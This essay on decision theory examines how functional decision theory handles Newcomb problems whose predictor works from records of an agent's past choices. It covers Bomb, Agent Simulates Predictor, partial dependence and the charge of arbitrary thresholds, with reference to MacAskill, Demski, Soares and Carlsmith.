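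An agent can learn what is in the box as surely by reading a complete record as by looking inside. But the predictor in the transparent problem forecasts how the agent will respond to what the agent is now seeing, and a record can't show that. When the agent made its tenth recorded choice, the record had only nine entries. No recorded choice was a response to the complete record, so the agent's present input is necessarily new. Soares makes a related point about copies of an agent. He allows that a later copy can share control over what followed from an earlier copy's choice, but only if the later copy hasn't yet observed the result, because after that the two are no longer true copies.

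An updateless agent can therefore choose separately what to do while the record is growing and what to do once it is complete. If no predictor will use today's choice, the best policy is again to one-box while the record is growing and two-box today. An updateless agent that two-boxed in the past should also two-box today, since leaving the $1,000 wouldn't change the record used for today's forecast.

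*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a similar policy for beating a simulator. An agent that can detect whether it is in the simulation should one-box if it is and two-box if it isn't. Detecting a simulation might be extremely difficult, but an agent facing a record-based predictor only has to know that the predictor has stopped recording its choices.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

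In the problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent does worse because it can work out the forecast. It has far more computing power than the predictor, so it runs the predictor's whole calculation before choosing. Once it knows the forecast, it regards the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out in general terms that an agent like this will two-box, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas a less sophisticated agent that was sure to one-box would have got $1 million.

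Demski concedes that formal theories in the style of FDT fail on this problem. He regards solving it as a requirement for a better account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a computation had a different result.

Any agent that can count can simulate a record-based predictor, and doing so doesn't hurt it in the current game. The predictor fills the box according to past choices, whether or not the agent can work out the forecast. With 98 one-boxings on record, the agent can conclude that the box is full, take both boxes, and leave with $1,001,000. The calculation would have hurt the agent only if it had reasoned the same way during the recorded games, because the record would then be full of two-boxings.

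### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb case is a harsher version of the transparent problem. The agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box, and the predictor has left a note saying that it expected the agent to pay $100 for the right-hand one. MacAskill uses the case to defend Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. An FDT agent that takes the left-hand box severely violates this principle, because it knowingly chooses the bomb over paying $100.

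Demski judges the policy by its prospects before the predictor acts. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases, so a policy of going left has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning the agent to death, while a policy of going right almost always costs $100. By expected value, going left is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He also thinks we shouldn't pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it, because we need that information to get the probabilities for judging a policy.

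This won't persuade someone who thinks the question is what to do now, when the agent can already see the bomb. Schwarz reacts the same way to a blackmail case in which paying $1 would prevent the agent's ruin. FDT recommends refusing to pay, which he thinks is insane because the agent can no longer avoid being threatened. But he admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

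The dispute disappears if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's past choices. Suppose it put the bomb on the left because the agent had gone right in every earlier game. The agent has read the complete record and can see the bomb. Going left today wouldn't have changed any of those earlier choices, so FDT and updateless choice both recommend going right and paying the $100. Armstrong reaches the same conclusion whenever the predictor doesn't simulate the agent and the agent knows what it predicted.

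MacAskill objects that FDT recommends a fatal choice when the predictor simulates the agent, and that it recommends two-boxing when the predictor uses cruder methods. When the forecast comes from a visible record, the feature of FDT behind the second objection also stops it from recommending the left-hand box. A defender can reasonably say that both verdicts come from one rule, which is to ask what would have been different if the function had returned something else.

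Another of Soares's arguments for acting against what one can see doesn't carry over to records. He divides a problem into the case where the predictor is right and the case where it is wrong. Everyone agrees on what to do if it is wrong. If it is right, an agent that imagines defying a known forecast is imagining a contradiction. But an agent that has read its record, 111, and knows that the predictor expects one-boxing can two-box without contradiction, and the forecast will just be wrong. The agent's choice determines which of the two cases it is in, so it can't begin by assuming either. Soares accepts that what matters is whether the prediction was sensitive to the choice, not merely whether it was correct.

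### Two proposals from 2026

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes to do without impossible worlds. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for another process in the world whose inputs and outputs match those of its own decision process, up to relabelling. It departs from CDT only if it has good evidence of this match and can gain by acting on it. The evidence can come from inspecting code, searching for inputs on which the two processes disagree, or running randomized trials of the predictor.

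In the post's example, a predictor checks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. The agent would need to see the gene change with its decision before accepting that the two correspond. The restarted program passes a test of this kind. Experimenters can give copies of the program different instructions, run each copy several times from its saved state, and check that its later choices match its earlier ones. A program that knows these results has good reason to one-box. An agent holding its complete record has no such evidence, because the entries stay the same however often it changes its mind. It falls back on CDT and takes both boxes.

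The post also recasts Bomb as a game against an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if he expects the company to pay. Refusing is the better policy against someone who can foresee it, although the company suffers badly on the rare occasion when he wrongly expects it to pay. Critics judge the refusal after the attack, while defenders judge the policy, and the post suggests that the word "rational" probably cannot settle which is correct. If the extortionist relies on the company's payment history, the company has an ordinary causal reason to refuse early demands, but not a final demand that nobody else will learn about.

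The other proposal, *commitment theory*, drops the claim that FDT's recommendations are rational choices. It recommends that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert and will be rescued only if the driver expects to be paid in town. Someone who made the general commitment before setting out will pay on arrival, even though paying then brings no further benefit. The theory's proponent says it gives the same advice as FDT without any claim about changing the past.

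Like any promise to one-box, this commitment can't influence a record-based predictor if it is made after the last recorded choice. The proponent recognises that a commitment made today might come too late to affect predictions based on an earlier self, but thinks people needn't worry because nobody has been modelling their earlier selves in enough detail. But a predictor that counts past choices doesn't need that detail.

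If people who make the commitment too late take it to cover whatever they should have promised before the recording began, honouring it today means taking both boxes, because the best promise at that time was to one-box until the recording ended and two-box afterwards. The commitment would require one-boxing today only if their earlier self could have adopted just one rule for every game, and they would then be giving up $1,000 to keep a promise they never made.

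## Partial dependence and the charge of arbitrary jumps

Many records include both choices the agent made with its current procedure and choices it made out of habit or with a procedure it has since dropped. An FDT agent facing such a record has to decide how much the forecast must depend on its decision to justify one-boxing, and at the usual payoffs very little dependence is enough.

### The threshold for one-boxing

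Let *q* be the probability that the forecast follows the output of the agent's procedure, so that the box is full if the procedure returns one-boxing and empty if it returns two-boxing. Otherwise, something unrelated to that output determines the forecast, and the box is full with some probability *r* either way. For an FDT agent,

- one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*);
- two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*)*r*.

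The terms containing *r* cancel, so one-boxing is better by 1,000,000 × *q* − 1,000. The agent one-boxes if *q* is above 0.001, and it doesn't need to know *r*.

An FDT agent that is 99% sure its decision has no bearing on the forecast should therefore still one-box, because the remaining 1% chance is worth $10,000 and one-boxing costs $1,000. It should two-box only if it can almost completely rule out dependence. In general, one-boxing is better when *q* exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so with $500,000 in the transparent box, *q* would have to exceed one half.

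Soares uses a similar mixture in *Notes on Can you control the past* (2022), an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He imagines a predictor with a 95% chance of reasoning correctly about the agent. When it reasons incorrectly, it still has an even chance of giving the right answer, so it is right 97.5% of the time overall. In the model above, *q* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.5. With the same *r*, a *q* of 0.001 gives an accuracy of 0.5005, the EDT agent's threshold.

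Carlsmith doubts that a given accuracy is always equivalent to some mixture of infallibility and something else. Soares agrees, but thinks the equivalence holds in simple problems where the agent cares only whether the predictor was right, not why.

With a record-based predictor, an FDT agent needs to know why the predictor is accurate, because accuracy alone doesn't determine *q*. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so the box is 80 percentage points more likely to be full for one-boxers. An EDT agent with a hidden record counts all 80 points. If a trait accounts for 79.95 of them and a shared procedure for the other 0.05, then *q* is only 0.0005 and the FDT agent two-boxes.

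### Estimating *q* for a record

Suppose a record contains 20 choices, and the predictor fills the box if more than 10 of them were to one-box. The agent made 4 of the choices with its present procedure and can't see the record. Suppose also that the procedure treats today's situation just as it treated the situations behind those 4 choices, so if today's output were different, all 4 would have been different too.

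If the procedure returns one-boxing, the record contains 4 one-boxings plus any among the other 16 choices. If it returns two-boxing, the record contains only those among the 16. The procedure's output therefore affects whether the box is full only when the other 16 choices include 7 to 10 one-boxings. With 6 or fewer, the box is empty either way, and with 11 or more, it is full either way.

The value of *q* is the probability of getting a number in that range, so it depends on how the agent used to choose. The table assumes that the agent made the 16 older choices independently, with the same probability of one-boxing each time.

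| Old rate of one-boxing | Probability that the 4 choices decide the forecast (*q*) | Gain from one-boxing for an FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | −$500 |
| 50% | 66.8% | +$666,700 |
| 90% | 0.33% | +$2,300 |
| 95% | 0.008% | −$900 |

The agent's present procedure produced a fifth of the record in every row, but that fifth can matter a great deal or hardly at all. An agent that used to one-box 95% of the time should two-box, because its older choices have almost certainly led the predictor to fill the box already.

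If the predictor instead filled the box at random, with a probability equal to the frequency of one-boxing in the record, *q* would be exactly 4/20, whatever the older choices were. Under that rule, an agent should one-box even if its present procedure produced only one of 500 recorded choices.

The agent may also be unsure when it adopted its present procedure. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% probability that the procedure produced those four choices and a 90% probability that it produced none of them. Each *q* in the table is then a tenth as large. The agent should still one-box if its old rate was 50%, but not if it was 90%.

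Demski's fairy tale raises the same question about other people's choices. On a list of 100 Scots, the ten who have read the tale can decide the forecast only if the other 90 are closely divided. If each of those 90 one-boxes with 60% probability, the readers decide the forecast about 22% of the time. At 80%, they decide it less than one time in a million. So the more reliably Scots one-box, the less reason the tale gives an FDT agent to one-box.

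### A process that grows into a predictor

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that FDT treats predictions very differently from mere statistical regularities, although there is no sharp line between them. He imagines a physical process S, like the lesion, that tends to make people one-box and also affects whether the opaque box contains money. If S does this without a predictor, FDT recommends two-boxing. In a second version, S affects the money through another agent, who examines S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and fills that person's box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, because somebody is making a prediction. He thinks it is arbitrary for this agent to matter so much, especially if the agent barely understands what they are doing.

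MacAskill also imagines a series of Newcomb problems in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor. If FDT recommends two-boxing at the start of the series and one-boxing at the end, a tiny change in S must reverse the advice at some point. He finds that very implausible.

Vaniver rejects the claim about the go-between. An FDT agent one-boxes only if it thinks S is logically downstream of its decision, and in the simplest graph S is still upstream even if someone examines it. A record-based predictor supports this reply. A clerk and a machine that count the same past choices will make the same forecast, whether or not the clerk understands the numbers. But if the go-between used S to work out what the agent's procedure would return, FDT could recommend one-boxing, because the go-between would then be a modelling predictor.

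The usual reply to the gradual series is that under any theory that requires agents to maximize something, the recommended choice will sometimes change abruptly. Vaniver gives the example of a traveller choosing the cheaper of two hotels. If the price of one rises slowly, the traveller eventually switches to the other. Similarly, someone may buy insurance once the risk passes a certain level. Armstrong imagines being unsure whether you face Newcomb's problem or a smoking lesion problem. As the lesion problem becomes more likely, the value of one-boxing gradually falls and the value of two-boxing rises, until two-boxing is better.

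Demski adds that CDT has thresholds too, for instance when a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in. Suppose a biased coin determines whether the predictor fills the box in advance, regardless of the agent's choice, or waits for the choice and fills the box to match. By the same algebra as before, a CDT agent one-boxes if the probability that the predictor waits is above 0.001.

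Near such a threshold, choosing the wrong act costs little. For an FDT agent, two-boxing is better by $100 at a *q* of 0.0009, and one-boxing is better by $100 at 0.0011. An abrupt change in the recommended act is therefore no reason to reject FDT, provided that *q* changes gradually.

### Does *q* change gradually?

The hotel and insurance examples assume that the price or the risk changes gradually, so a tiny change in a hotel's price only slightly changes the value of staying there. MacAskill can deny that *q* changes gradually. If S either runs the agent's procedure or doesn't, a tiny change to S could raise *q* from 0 to 1, and the gain from one-boxing would rise from −$1,000 to $999,000.

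Defenders of FDT can't simply dismiss this concern, since some of them appeal to continuity too. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares argues that an agent shouldn't behave very differently just because a predictor is nearly perfect rather than perfect. He uses this to argue that what an agent should do when the predictor is certainly right also matters when it is only probably right.

In some cases *q* does change gradually. If S runs the agent's procedure but random faults sometimes corrupt the result, *q* will rise steadily as the faults become rarer. If the agent doesn't know how S works, *q* can also rise as the agent becomes more confident that S runs its procedure. But MacAskill's series could contain no random faults, and the agent could know every physical detail of S. For *q* to change gradually there, S would have to run the agent's procedure to a degree, and FDT has no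 agreed way of measuring that.

With a record-based predictor, the problem comes from the agent's history, because the agent may have revised its way of deciding a little after every recorded choice. The predictor itself only tallies past choices and never becomes more like an agent. If any revision creates a new procedure, none of the old choices came from the present one, and *q* is 0. But if small revisions never do, all of the old choices may count as coming from the present procedure, however much the agent's way of deciding has changed since the first. A cut-off between these extremes would be hard to justify.

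Moving the cut-off by one choice can change the value of one-boxing by more than $150,000. Suppose that, in the same record of 20 choices, the agent made every choice before the cut-off as if by tossing a fair coin. Then *q* is about 0.18 if only the latest choice counts as coming from the present procedure, 0.35 if the last two do, 0.52 if the last three do, and 0.67 if the last four do.

We could avoid a cut-off by giving each old choice a probability of having been different if the present procedure had returned something else. If these probabilities declined gradually with the age of the choice, *q* would change gradually too. But we would still have to explain where the probabilities come from, which is the hardest part of the problem.

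*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice from its version of FDT can switch several times as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. The agent two-boxes against a predictor that uses nationality, usually two-boxes against a shrewd person with a good gut sense of who will one-box, and one-boxes against a full simulator unless it can tell that it is outside the simulation. The post argues in defense that each switch occurs where a match between the agent's procedure and something else in the world becomes usable or stops being usable.

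The post's calculation is essentially the *q* model. The agent weights each possible match by the probability that it is real, and otherwise makes the same assumptions as a CDT agent. The advice about the shrewd person is therefore puzzling, because at the standard payoffs two-boxing is right only if *q* is below 0.001. For *q* to be that low, the person's gut sense would have to be almost completely unresponsive to the agent's decision.

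The post's search rule also limits the agent to matches that are likely to be real, by some fixed standard. If that standard were 50%, an agent that thought a match was 49% likely would ignore an expected gain of $489,000. The rule would then create the kind of jump MacAskill objects to. Weighting every match by its probability would remove the jump, but a real agent can't spend unlimited time on far-fetched possibilities.

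### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill's next objection is that there may be no fact about what *q* should be, because no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign means what it means to us, the calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours. MacAskill thinks that whether the two algorithms are the same depends only on how we interpret the display.

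He concludes that FDT's advice is indeterminate even when the predictor simulates the agent, since whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on interpretation. He adds that, on most accounts of computation, a single physical process can run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure under some interpretation. The FDT agent would then have to imagine a different economy when it imagined choosing differently.

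Armstrong agrees that FDT is indeterminate but thinks the calculators are a bad example because they are *isomorphic*, meaning that relabelling turns one into the other. If a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" when the agent outputs "two-box", the agent can still compare what happens if they both take two boxes with what happens if they both take one. The simulation may use more power or run at a different speed, but those differences don't affect the payoff.

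*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes relabelling more precise. Two functions *f* and *g* match if running *f* and relabelling its output always gives the same result as relabelling the input and running *g*. For the calculators, the inputs keep their labels and the outputs gain or lose a minus sign. On the economy, the post replies that nobody has proposed a match an agent could understand and use.

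This test is demanding only if the outputs vary. Suppose an agent has one-boxed in every recorded game, and its front door has always been green. If we relabel "one-boxing" as "green", the agent's choices match the colour of its door in every game. To exclude such matches, we need to know whether the two would still agree if the agent chose differently, which we can't learn from a completed record.

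Minus signs aren't much of a problem for a record-based predictor, since it logs the same kind of act that it forecasts. It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the agent's procedure. Suppose an agent used to go by a rough sense of which choice pays best and now calculates expected values. If its procedure is "choose whatever seems most profitable", it may have used that procedure for all 20 recorded choices, so *q* would be 1. If its procedure is the exact calculation, it may have used it for only the last four, and *q* could be as low as 0.00008. Armstrong would use the description relevant to the problem, but both descriptions concern how the agent chooses between boxes, so we can't pick one by relevance.

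Demski concedes that this is a big challenge for FDT, but he thinks some simplified theories show the idea can work. In one, the agent gets a well-defined set of possibilities from what it can prove about its own actions, although it is deterministic and will take only one action. He also believes we need facts about which computations a system runs for purposes outside decision theory, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. MacAskill could avoid this argument by denying that suffering is a matter of computation. On the economy, Demski agrees with MacAskill that a successful account of FDT shouldn't have that consequence.

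Demski also compares dependence with probability. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are partly subjective, so the dependences could be subjective too. He admits that the added indeterminacy still makes things worse. The two differ, however, because an agent can correct a mistaken belief about what its record contains by reading the record, but can't learn that way what the record would have contained if its procedure had returned something else. Two FDT agents with the same evidence could therefore keep disagreeing about *q*, with no obvious way to show that either was wrong.

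Bentham's Bulldog has since argued that claims about what would follow if a function had returned a different output can never be made precise. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply defending FDT's recommendations, sets this objection aside because its writer doesn't know the research well enough.

### Imperfect twins

Carlsmith considers partial dependence in a prisoner's dilemma between copies of a deterministic program. Each copy can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. If the copies are perfect and receive identical inputs, they must make the same choice, and Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy not to cooperate. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so an FDT agent should cooperate if there is a probability above 0.001 that its twin's choice follows the output of its own procedure.

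Carlsmith then makes the twins less alike. There might be small copying errors, or one twin might have a blue hat and the other a red one. With these differences, the twins might not write exactly the same words on a whiteboard, but they would probably still make the same choice about the money. Carlsmith would cooperate even with a twin whose goals were different, if their choices were correlated enough and mutual cooperation paid well enough. His argument relies on the correlation, whereas an FDT agent also needs to know that a shared procedure explains it.

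In another variation, one twin sees a light that means the other has already chosen. Carlsmith thinks the light is more likely to affect the choice than the colour of a hat, because some people who see it will decide that they can no longer influence their twin and may as well take the $1,000. Since the other twin chose without seeing the light, it is unclear whether cooperating after seeing it makes it more likely that the other twin cooperated.

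An agent facing a record-based predictor is like the twin who sees the light, and its earlier self is like the twin who has already chosen. If the agent two-boxes because it knows that the recording is over, its decision is little evidence of what its earlier self did. But an agent may not know whether this knowledge has affected its reasoning. Suppose the predictor forecasts by repeating a single past choice that the agent can't remember. If there is even a 1% probability that the agent is running the same procedure as before and that knowing the recording is over doesn't affect it, then *q* is at least 0.01 and FDT recommends one-boxing.
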